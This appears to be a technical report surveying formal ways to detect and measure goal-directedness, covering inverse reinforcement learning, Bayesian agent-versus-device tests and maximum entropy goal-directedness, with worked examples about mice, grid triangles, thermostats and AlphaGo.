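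Systems that choose at random fail the condition because of a fact about averages. Suppose that a machine makes a single choice and presses the lever with probability q. Then

P(success) = q · P(success if it presses) + (1 − q) · P(success if it pulls)

An average cannot be higher than both of the numbers it averages, so at least one of the two fixed machines, the one that always presses or the one that always pulls, does at least as well as the random machine. The random machine is therefore never the single best. McGregor and colleagues extend this reasoning to policies of any length.

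This does not work as a criterion for goal-directedness. A stone that always falls meets it, but a mouse that gets to the cheese eight times out of ten does not. McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of no-go theorem. Systems that are optimal for some task have no distinctive behaviour by which an observer could recognise them, except that they are deterministic. They also acknowledge that their framework does not capture Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The framework identifies which attributions are consistent with the behaviour, but not which are useful.

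They suspect that the answer lies in the limits of real systems, and one of their examples shows how much these limits matter. A driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look the same and the driver has no memory. If the driver continues past any exit with probability c, the chance of leaving at the second is c(1 − c), which is highest, at 1/4, when c is 1/2. Tossing a coin at every exit is therefore the best policy for a driver without a memory, though a driver who could count to two would always succeed. Someone who sees a car leave motorways at random could conclude that the driver has no goal, or that the driver has a goal but no memory and is doing as well as possible. To decide between these explanations, the observer needs to know what the driver is capable of.

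### How attributed beliefs change over time

McGregor and colleagues found that also requiring an interpretation to make sense over time barely restricts the observer. Under this requirement, the beliefs she attributes to a system at one moment must follow from those she attributed earlier and from what the system has observed since. The requirement is easy to meet because, if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, what remains of the policy after some steps is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, but besides using the system's actions and observations, it assumes that success has not happened yet, even if it has.

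This makes sense because only the first success counts. Suppose a system's first step has a 90 per cent chance of success. Success takes it to room X and failure to room Y, which looks the same. Only action A would bring another success in X, and only action B would bring success in Y. With ordinary updating, the system would believe it was probably in X and do A. But in X it has already achieved its goal, so its choice matters only in Y, and it should do B. It behaves as if it were certain of being in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, because the goal affects which beliefs the observer should attribute. Ordinary updating is enough if the observer rewrites the environment so that success can occur at most once. The result doesn't extend to the driver without a memory, whose coin-tossing has no interpretation that updates in this way.

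Even when the updated attribution is available, it is only one of many that fit the later behaviour, so requiring consistency over time does little to narrow down the system's goal.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, place stronger conditions on the interpreter by looking inside the system. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the decision-maker cannot see the state directly and must infer it from imperfect signals. Biehl and Virgo start with a machine whose internal states and their dynamics are fully known, which they admit is a strong assumption. The interpreter assigns each internal state a belief, which consists of probabilities for the hidden states of some imagined world. When an input moves the machine from one internal state to another, the assigned beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires. The machine's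 output must also be the best action given the belief.

In one worked example, a machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, and the machine gives one output when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. If the interpreter reads the number as the probability that the hidden state is "1", the machine solves a known decision problem exactly. The beliefs this attributes to the machine must be consistent, but they need not be true of its real surroundings.

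Although Biehl and Virgo's conditions can exclude interpretations that fit the behaviour but not the internal states, they don't remove the triviality problem. For a deterministic machine, the interpreter can imagine a hidden world whose state is an exact copy of the machine's internal state, and a goal that rewards whatever output the machine gives in that state. Under this interpretation, the machine knows its world perfectly and always acts optimally. Examining internal states therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself if the interpreter can still invent any goal.

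### When the system does have a goal

If the triviality problem were solved and everyone agreed that a system was pursuing a goal, we would still have to work out which one. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the goal from behaviour. In the standard version, the observer knows how the environment works, sees what the system does and assumes that it acts optimally. (Work on IRL usually uses the term "reward function", which gives a number for each state and action, where this report uses "utility".) Even under these assumptions, the goal can remain ambiguous. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng's classic result that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good.

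Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which policy is best, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day was warmest. The rest is more serious. The mouse, for example, may be after the cheese or may just favour the right-hand side.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that well-chosen experiments can remove the serious part. According to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, it is enough to observe optimal behaviour in a class of environments that includes every way in which actions could lead to new states. A simple case shows how experiments can pin down a number. Suppose that a mouse likes cheese best, then a seed, then nothing. The experimenter sets the value of cheese at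 1 and of nothing at 0, which she may do because constants and scale are arbitrary. The value of the seed, u, is unknown. She builds a track where going left always leads to the seed, while going right leads to cheese with probability p and otherwise to nothing. The expected values are

left: u
right: p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

An optimal mouse goes right when p is greater than u, the value of the seed. If an experimenter varies p and the mouse switches sides at 0.6, then u is 0.6.

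This inference depends on the mouse knowing the odds, choosing optimally and valuing the seed equally on every track. The experimenter must also be able to build the tracks she needs. Optimal choice is the least realistic of these assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann examined what happens without it.

### Preferences and mistakes

In their framework, a system consists of a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it includes all of the system's skill and all of its errors. An observer who knows the policy wants to work out both. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, at least four pairs fit:

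- a good planner, with a reward for getting cheese
- a planner that always chooses the worst option, with a penalty for getting cheese
- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces this policy, with no reward for anything
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward for each action that the mouse in fact takes

More generally, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Amin and Singh's method does not solve this problem, because a mouse that hates cheese and always chooses the worst option would behave exactly like a sensible cheese-lover on every possible track. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that someone who infers a person's reward function from behaviour alone, and then acts to maximise it, cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the greatest possible loss by that person's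 real standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't rule out the cheese-hating mouse, which most people would find far-fetched. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The shortest program for any pair that fits the mouse, including the sensible one, can be extended by a few lines that apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the mouse's policy, and then repackage that policy as the third or fourth pair on the list. The shortest programs for those two pairs are therefore at most a few lines longer than the program for the simplest pair that fits. Turning the cheese-lover into the cheese-hater takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward.

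The proof assumes a programming language in which these steps are short. Someone could design a language in which a single character stood for the sensible pair and every other pair took a very long program, but they would first have to decide which pair was right.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible account of a person has to describe that person's biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are errors, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. A description of someone's errors therefore seems to contain information that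 is not in their behaviour. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem remains without it, because we cannot use simplicity to choose between the cheese-lover and the cheese-hater if they are about equally simple.

People still judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. Designers of IRL systems have to build in similar assumptions. A common choice is noisy rationality, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value, so that worse mistakes are rarer. This accounts for occasional mistakes but not systematic ones, so someone who makes the same mistake every day will appear to want its result.

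This is less of a problem for measuring goal-directedness than for helping the mouse, which requires knowing whether it likes cheese. A measure only has to establish whether the mouse's behaviour is organised around getting cheese. The lover and the hater both end up at the cheese wherever the experimenter puts it, so the measure doesn't need to distinguish them. The planner that ignores rewards is a bigger problem because it explains the same behaviour without any goal. To set it aside, an observer needs a reason to prefer a description with a goal to one without, and the simplicity of the planner and reward pair as a whole doesn't provide one.

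### Ways out and what they assume

All the trivial interpretations exploit the freedom to choose any goal after seeing the behaviour, so the remedies limit that freedom.

The most natural limit is to penalise complicated goals. A utility function that lists the right action for every history can be as long as a list of the behaviour itself, like Dennett's dot-by-dot listing, while "get the cheese" is short. The penalty requires a language for measuring length and a fixed rule for how goals lead to actions. Without that rule, Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs become possible again. The penalty works well against elaborate invented goals, but not against trivial ones. "Pull the chain" is about as short as a goal can be, so the chain-pulling machine still counts as goal-directed. To exclude it, the observer would also have to check whether a description without a goal accounts for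 its behaviour just as well.

Another option is to forbid goals that refer to the system's own actions, which rules out "pull the chain" and Shah's formula. The analyst then has to distinguish what a system does from what it brings about. That is easy for the mouse, whose steps are separate from the cheese, but harder for a dancer, whose goal is the movements themselves. Even for the machine, someone could replace "pull the chain" with "have the chain move", which is an outcome. The ban also doesn't address the zero utility function or the doom environment, since neither refers to actions. For those cases, the analyst needs a further rule that a goal must make some policies better than others.

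She could instead list candidate goals in advance, such as food, water, warmth and safety, and consider only those. The machine would do badly on all four. This is probably the most practical remedy, and it prevents anyone from fitting the goal to the behaviour afterwards. However, a system whose real goal was missing from the list would look aimless.

Finally, an experimenter can vary the environment. If she swaps the effects of the lever and the chain, a rat that wants pellets should switch once it discovers the change, while the machine will keep pulling the chain. This seems to be the strongest remedy, because the system has to do something new, and a goal fixed beforehand can't have been tailored to it. But a history records which environment the system has been in, so Shah's formula can assign reward to pulling before the swap and to pressing after it, and can fit any other result too.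 The experiment is therefore informative only if the analyst has also limited what goals may refer to and commits to a goal before seeing the new behaviour.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Each of these remedies adds something that isn't in the behaviour itself. Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, extend this point to agency in general, which they describe as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, much as a passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground.

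A frame, as they use the term, consists of four choices by the observer: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use in judging whether the system is the source of its actions, what makes the pursuit of a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They point out that an observer can credit even a broken thermostat, stuck at twenty degrees, with the goal of setting the temperature to twenty degrees, and a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To call these goals meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as Dennett's appeal to usefulness. The observer also needs a further principle to judge adaptation, because a policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive in one sense but is also a fixed rule that never changes.

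Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. They show that a measure needs such choices, but their claim that the choices are arbitrary is harder to accept. The zero reward function fits every behaviour but predicts none, so anyone who wants predictions has a reason to reject it. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice of frame. The analogy with motion is also incomplete. Physicists have a formula for converting a speed measured from the train into a speed measured from the ground, but the paper gives no rule for converting a judgement about agency from one frame to another.

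The choice of boundary can make a large difference, as one of their examples shows. A learning program often uses a random number generator, which the analyst can count as part of the program or as part of its surroundings. This choice changes the result of applying McGregor and colleagues' theorem to the same program. If the generator is inside, the program may act at random, in which case it is not the single best policy for any teleo-environment. If the generator is outside, its numbers are just another input, so the program is deterministic and is the single best policy for at least one teleo-environment. An analyst who can read the generator's output can predict every move and has good reason to place the generator outside, but one who sees only the moves has to treat it as part of the program.

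## When does a goal explain behaviour better than a mechanism?

Almost any behaviour fits some goal, so finding one that fits is informative only if descriptions without a goal fit worse. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. A device description gives a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall ahead, turn". An agent description gives a goal, and the observer has to work out which actions would serve it. The same robot can be described both ways, and the method uses a record of what the robot sensed and did to calculate the probability that it is an agent.

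### The two mixtures

The observer does not know which rule or which goal to try, so she tries many at once. She gives each rule d a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and averages the probabilities that the rules assign to the recorded moves. She does the same for the goals, u:

D = Σ weight(d) · P(moves | inputs, d)
G = Σ weight(u) · P(moves | inputs, u)

Orseau and colleagues call these averages mixtures. If the observer starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

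P(agent | moves) = G / (G + D)

To get probabilities from a goal, she also has to assume how reliably the system pursues it. Orseau and colleagues assume that at each step the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. If several actions tie for best, they share the 1 − ε equally. Under this assumption, the utility function that is zero everywhere predicts behaviour no better than guessing, because it makes all actions equally good.

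The observer doesn't know the error rate ε either, so she averages over all values from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely. Suppose there are A possible actions and exactly one of them is best at each step. For a system that took the best action k times and some other action m times, the average is

P(moves | u) = (1/(A − 1))ᵐ · ∫₀¹ (1 − ε)ᵏ εᵐ dε = (1/(A − 1))ᵐ · k! m! / (k + m + 1)!

A mouse with two possible moves that makes the best one ten times out of ten gets 10!/11!, or 1/11. If it makes the best move eight times out of ten, it gets 8! 2!/11!, or 1/495.

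The device mixture depends on what a device can react to. In the experiments, a yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, it can react only to its context, which consists of its last move and whatever is in the square directly ahead. In each context it has fixed but unknown probabilities of making each of the four moves, and the observer averages over all possible values of these too. If the triangle made the four moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times in a context, n times in total, that context contributes

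3! · n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! / (n + 3)!

and D is the product over all contexts.

### Ten moves to the right

Suppose the triangle is moving to the right across an open floor, with the red balloon straight ahead and the other three behind. It makes ten more moves to the right without yet reaching the balloon. All ten moves happen in the same context, and each is the single best move towards the balloon.

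An observer who treats the triangle as a device has no idea at first which of the four moves it favours in this context, so she gives the first move to the right a probability of 1/4. After seeing it, she gives the next one 2/5, then 3/6, and so on up to 10/13 for the tenth. The probability she gives to all ten moves is the product of these, 3! 10!/13!, or 1/286.

An observer who thinks the triangle is after the red balloon already knows which move to expect and only has to learn how reliable the triangle is. Her probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, which multiply to 1/11. But she did not know in advance that the goal was the red balloon. With four equally likely goals, the result is 1/44. (The other three add almost nothing, since all ten moves would have been mistakes.) The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore

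(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87

This can also be read as a test of compression, much like Dennett's test for real patterns. An event of probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to record in a suitable code. Listing ten moves with four options each takes 20 bits. The same moves take about 8.2 bits using the device description and about 5.5 using the agent description.

### How much the priors matter

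If the observer had allowed for 26 possible goals instead of four, the agent mixture would assign the triangle's same ten moves a probability of 1/11 · 1/26, which is also 1/286, and the probability of agency would fall to one half. An observer who considers still more goals will conclude that the triangle is probably a device.

More evidence can outweigh the choice of how many candidate goals to include. After T moves to the right, with N candidate goals, the odds in favour of agency are (T + 2)(T + 3) to 6N. A hundred moves would make the odds about 67 to 1 even with 26 goals. But a puck sliding across ice towards the balloon would produce the same odds. The odds grow because the observer has less to learn about an agent than about a device, and so assigns less probability to moves that never happen.

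How the observer treats errors matters just as much. Suppose the observer keeps four goals but gives half the weight in each mixture to systems that never err, meaning devices that always do the same thing in the same context and agents that always take the best action. The agent mixture then gives the ten moves a probability of about 0.136 and the device mixture about 0.127, so the probability of agency is only 0.52. That seems a more sensible value for a system that has only gone straight on.

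The two classes also use different information. The observer calculates the best move towards a balloon from the whole map, but the device reacts only to one square and one past move. A device that could react to its position on the grid could turn wherever the route to the balloon turns. This difference in access to the map is a hidden part of the prior, and it can favour the agent whenever the best route requires different moves in the same context.

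### Universal priors

Orseau and colleagues also considered more general priors but did not use them in the experiments. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior covers every rule a computer program can carry out. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. If any program predicts the system well, the weighted mixture of programs will soon predict it almost as well.

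However, this class of devices includes the agents. One of the programs is an interpreter that takes a goal and works out the best actions for it. If the interpreter is c bits long, an agent whose goal takes ℓ bits is also a device of roughly ℓ + c bits. The odds in favour of agency can therefore never rise much above 2ᶜ to 1, however long the observer watches. In a programming language with a built-in planner, c would be close to zero, and the odds could hardly rise above 1 to 1. The choice of language can therefore settle the result before the system has done anything, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also depends on that choice.

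Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior weakens this effect by also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Planning takes time, so the prior penalises a device that has to plan each move, and such a device can no longer easily substitute for an agent. The speed prior is computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but Filan, Leike and Hutter showed in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) that computing it can take exponential time.

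The speed prior creates the opposite problem. It penalises devices for their computing time, but the method doesn't penalise agents for the time needed to work out their best actions. If every device can also be written as an agent, for example with Shah's utility function that rewards whatever the system does, then the method may classify everything as an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a goal of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−2ℓ), so a ten-bit goal would have a weight of about one in a million instead of one in a thousand. They give no particular reason for doubling the length. The change penalises long, invented goals, but it also penalises genuine goals that happen to be complicated.

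McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system is the single best policy for some task, and they see this as a challenge to this Bayesian approach, which Simon McGregor also worked on. The Bayesian test doesn't need agents to behave distinctively, because it gives a low prior weight to a goal made up to fit a particular record. But the theorem means that the test can separate agents from devices only through its priors and the limits it places on each class.

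### The triangle in the grid

In the experiments, Orseau and colleagues could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves they chose, so the test assessed only its path, not anything inside it. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to a path. A lower number means a better prediction, and a mixture that scores one point lower than another assigned the path about 2.7 times the probability.

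| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Changing target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

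For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 points means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of agency. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the method still classified it as an agent. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon is hard to reach, which offset the detours.

They admit that one might be tempted to say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but think this loses its appeal once the simple rule is known. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the only candidate goals were the four balloons. The device description beat balloon-seeking but was never compared with wall-avoidance. If "avoid walls" had been a candidate goal, the result might have been much closer.

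The changing target needed a different agent mixture. The triangle set off towards one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. Treated as the pursuit of a single goal, this path is full of mistakes, and the agent mixture scored 92.14, far worse than the device mixture. But the cognitive scientist Chris Baker and colleagues had pointed out that people often change goals on the way. Orseau and colleagues therefore used a mixture over sequences of goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) of switching at step t. They also replaced the integral over ε with fifty fixed values, because the integral did not work well with switching. With these changes, the score fell to 30.30. For a system that never switches, allowing for switches adds at most log(t + 1) to the score by step t, which is a small penalty. The penalty is larger for frequent switching, because the mixture has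 to account for each new target, and the method would not help with a triangle that changed its target at every step. The switching mixture can therefore handle the changes of goal that caused trouble for the persistence test.

For the random path, the method gave a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device. This is misleading, because both mixtures predicted the path worse than giving every move a probability of 1/4, which would have scored 100 · ln 4, or about 138.6. G / (G + D) compares the two descriptions only with each other, so a high probability of being a device can mean that a mechanical rule predicts well, or just that it predicts slightly less badly than a goal does. An observer should look at the two scores as well as the final probability.

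### The stone, the thermostat and AlphaGo

Orseau and colleagues apply the same reasoning informally to three of Dennett's examples. One is a thrown stone, which falls along a parabola. Saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it takes that path rather than another. Newton's laws give the whole path, so the device description is better.

A thermostat is a borderline case. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as long as "keep the temperature close to the setting", and both predict the same behaviour. The comparison then depends on small differences in how the observer words the two descriptions. This agrees with Dennett's view that the thermostat is about the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance makes sense.

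AlphaGo's policy network is a more surprising case. It takes a position and outputs probabilities for moves, and like the value network, it plays at a high level without search. A device description covers this kind of purely reactive system, but it would consist mostly of an enormous list of numbers with no obvious pattern, whereas "It wants to win at Go" takes a few words. A system can therefore be a clear case of an agent on this test without planning, which is what Shimi wanted from a definition that ignores internals.

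The goal description simplifies prediction less than it seems to. To predict a move from the goal of winning, an observer also needs the rules of Go and a way to find good moves, and nobody can calculate perfect play. The formula would also misjudge the network's errors, because it treats all moves other than the best as equally likely mistakes, while a strong player's mistakes are mostly moves that are nearly as good. The goal description is much better at predicting that the network will usually beat a weaker opponent, which would be very hard to work out from the list of numbers.

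*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a related measure by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which makes the idea of compression explicit. For each candidate goal, one finds the simplest policy that serves the goal at least as well as the system does, then subtracts the goal's complexity from the policy's. The system's score is the largest difference for any goal. AlphaGo's network should score highly, because winning at Go is easy to state while any policy that wins as often is probably complicated. The sliding puck should score close to zero, because the policy "keep going right" reaches the balloon just as well and is no more complex than the goal.

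### Small behaviours and lucky objects

Kenton and colleagues object that compression cannot work when a system has very few possible behaviours. If the system only ever chooses between two options, the description of its policy is already so short that a goal cannot shorten it.

If the machine in the box with the lever and the chain is always in the same context, and the candidate goals are moving the chain and moving the lever, the device formula for two actions becomes k! m!/(k + m + 1)!, which is identical to the agent formula. The probability of agency therefore stays at one half, whether the machine always pulls the chain, alternates or acts at random, and however long the observer watches.

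A mouse that also has two moves gives slightly stronger evidence of agency, because the cheese is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. If the mouse gets the cheese five times on each side, the device mixture needs a separate habit for each side and assigns this behaviour a probability of 1/6 · 1/6, or 1/36. The agent mixture assigns it 1/11, so the probability of agency is about 0.77. But if the observer knew that the mouse never varied its behaviour, there would be only four possible rules (left or right for each position of the cheese) and two possible goals (get the cheese or avoid it). The probability of agency would then be 2/3, and further trials could not raise it. The objection is therefore right about small problems, but it weakens as one goal replaces a longer list of rules. A result near one half in a small problem is inconclusive rather than evidence that the system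 has no goal.

The other objection concerns objects that are optimal by accident. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They argue that because the test depends only on what a system actually does, it may classify the rock as an agent that wants to stop the water.

The rock is a weak example, because "it stays where it is" is at least as short as any goal. An observer with reasonable priors would call it a device or remain undecided. The puck is a better example, since it scores 0.87 after ten moves in the worked example. Better priors would fix that, but they would not help with a toy car that plays back a recording of the moves along a winding route to the balloon. The car's route fits a short goal and no short rule about walls and floors, so the observer would call the car an agent. Such a match is very unlikely to arise by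 chance, and here the person who made the recording presumably wanted to reach the balloon. But the car itself would drive the same route if the balloon were gone.

The observer can move the balloon and keep applying Bayes' rule as the record continues. Suppose she puts the red balloon behind the puck after its ten moves, and the puck slides another ten squares to the right. If the puck were pursuing the balloon, all ten new moves would be mistakes, while the device description predicts them better and better. The probability of agency drops from 0.87 to less than one in a million. Kenton and colleagues' objection therefore applies to records from a single unchanging situation, the only kind that Orseau and colleagues tested.

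## How much of the behaviour does a goal predict?

The test for agents and devices estimates the probability that a system is an agent, not how strongly it pursues its goal. Given a long enough record, the test can classify both a mouse that gets the cheese eight times out of ten and a mouse that never misses as almost certainly agents. MacDermott and colleagues designed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) to capture the difference between the two mice. MEG drops the device description and measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does.

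### The most random way to do equally well

A goal predicts nothing until the observer adds an assumption about how well the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the system could have, from the worst to the best, and take the most random policy that reaches each level. They are following Edwin Jaynes's 1957 principle of maximum entropy, the principle of choosing the most random probability distribution that fits one's assumptions, because any other choice would add more.

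Entropy measures randomness. It is the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability of the action the system takes. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69, and an action that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Suppose getting the cheese on the short track is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. A mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It could do this in many ways, such as going to the cheese 80 per cent of the time whichever side the cheese is on, or going every time when the cheese is on the left but only 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right. The first policy has an entropy of 0.50 and the second an average entropy of 0.34. No policy with an expected utility of 0.6 has a higher entropy than the first.

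For a single choice, the most random policy at each level of success has the form

P(a | s) = exp(β · EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β · EU(a′, s))

where EU(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy chooses at random. As β grows, the policy favours the better actions more and more sharply, and in the limit it always takes a best one. A negative β favours the worse actions.

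Unlike Orseau and colleagues' formula, this rule makes an error less likely the more it costs.

MEG is the margin by which the best of these model policies outpredicts guessing:

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln P_β(D | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the observed policy, the sum runs over its decisions D, n is the number of options at each decision, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. A standard score for a prediction is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the action taken. The score is 0 if the prediction was certain and right, and negative otherwise.

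### The mouse that sometimes misses

Take a fallible mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side. The model mouse goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. (MacDermott and colleagues label this model policy 0.8, which is its chance of getting the cheese. Its expected utility is 0.6.) The scores are

model: 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50
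guessing: ln 0.5 = −0.69
MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

For a perfect mouse, the best β is infinite. The model then predicts every move with certainty and scores 0, so MEG is 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence a policy provides for a goal over pure chance. If the fallible mouse gets the cheese in eight runs out of ten, that record is about seven times as probable under its best model as under guessing. For a perfect mouse, the ratio after ten runs is 1,024.

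The mouse that always finds the cheese on the left but only six times out of ten on the right also has a MEG of 0.19, because in an MDP the score for a known goal depends on a policy only through its expected utility. An observer who knew this mouse's exact policy would beat guessing by 0.36, and the cheese goal accounts for a little over half of that improvement. If a mouse always runs right, wherever the cheese is, an observer who knew its policy would beat guessing by 0.69, and the cheese goal accounts for none of it.

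Because it depends only on success, the score also cannot tell a half-hearted mouse from an eager one with a poor nose.

Luck also affects the estimated score when the record is short. An observer who has only a list of runs can average over them instead of over the policy, and MacDermott and colleagues call the result an unbiased estimate. That is true for a β fixed in advance, but choosing the β that best fits the same runs biases the estimate upwards. A mouse that chooses by coin toss has a true score of 0, but its estimated score is 0.02 if it gets the cheese in either four or six of ten runs. Over many sets of ten runs, its estimates would average about 0.05. The bias shrinks with more runs, but it is probably larger when the observer also searches through many possible goals.

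### Rescaling, reversing and the limits of the score

Doubling all the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change MEG, because halving β offsets the doubling and the constant cancels out of the formula. MacDermott and colleagues contrast this with using the utilities directly in the formula with β fixed at 1, as researchers often do in a related form of inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling the utilities would then improve the perfect mouse's prediction score from −0.13 to −0.018, though its behaviour is the same. It would worsen the fallible mouse's score from −0.53 to −0.82, which is below the −0.69 for guessing.

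MEG also stays the same if the analyst multiplies the utilities by a negative number, which turns a liking for cheese into a dislike. A mouse that misses the cheese eight times out of ten therefore also scores 0.19, with β = −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, and that missing the cheese so regularly is no more likely to be an accident than getting it equally often. They add that anyone who disagrees can put a minus sign in front of the score when a policy does worse than random. Everitt and colleagues' measure, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), gives negative values in that case.

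The minimum MEG is 0, which is the score of any policy that chooses uniformly at random. The maximum is the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only best policy for the goal, or the only worst one. Tasks with more decisions and more options allow higher scores, so a score from a single fork in a track is not comparable with one from a large maze.

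Finally, a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. Nothing the mouse does changes whether it snows, so every policy has the same expected utility for snow. The most random of those policies picks actions with equal probability, so it predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than guessing.

### Means that look like ends

Suppose that the mouse's choices affect its hunger tonight only through whether it gets the cheese. With the cheese it will be full with probability 0.9, and without it with probability 0.3. An analyst who thinks that the mouse cares only about being full, and values that at +1 and hunger at −1, can work out what the cheese is worth to it:

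with cheese: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8
without cheese: 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4

Every policy has the same expected utility whether she counts fullness directly or counts cheese at these values, so both goals lead to the same model policies and the same score.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a general version. Let T be a later outcome and S an earlier one, such that anyone who knows S learns nothing more about T from the system's decisions. Then

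MEG for T ≤ MEG for S

To prove this, they give each value of S the average utility of the later outcomes that follow from it, as in the example. Every goal about T then has an equivalent goal about S. Some goals about S may have no equivalent for T, so the score for S can be higher. They call S a pseudo-terminal goal because it looks like something the system wants for its own sake.

The theorem is useful to anyone worried about a system with distant aims, because evidence of those aims must appear early. MacDermott and colleagues explain that if an agent has aims for next week, its behaviour must also look directed at some outcome tomorrow. This holds only if "tomorrow" includes everything through which the agent's choices affect next week. Suppose a mouse wants to be comfortable, so it fetches cheese on cold days and water on hot ones. Cheese alone would look like a weak goal, because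 the mouse leaves it half the time. For the theorem to apply, the analyst has to include the weather in S.

The same result limits what MEG can show about motives. On the simple track, the fallible mouse scores 0.19 both for getting the cheese and for being full tonight, and no number of further runs would distinguish the two goals.

### When nobody knows the goal

An analyst may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. For such cases, they define MEG as the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves.

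The analyst can also name just a target variable and allow every utility function of it. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three such functions. One favours getting the cheese, one favours not getting it and one is indifferent. The first two give the fallible mouse 0.19 and the third gives 0, so the mouse's score for this target is 0.19.

The target has to include something the system can affect, but it can include other things too. Suppose a track has cheese at one end and a seed at the other, in random order, and a trained mouse always fetches the cheese when a green lamp is on and the seed when a red lamp is on. Each lamp is on half the time. If the target is only which food the mouse gets, the score is 0, because the mouse takes each food equally often. If the target also includes the colour of the lamp, the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues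 make the same point about agents that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness shows fully only if the target includes the instruction.

The choice of target also addresses the triviality problem. If the utility function is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score when the target is its own actions, so the target excludes actions.

### Computing the score in a longer task

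On a longer track, each move affects what the mouse can do next, so the analyst has to value a move by what is likely to follow. MacDermott and colleagues use a method that Brian Ziebart developed for inverse reinforcement learning, called soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. The value of a last action is just its expected utility. At each earlier step t,

Q_t(s, a) = E[ U_t + (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β · Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)) ]

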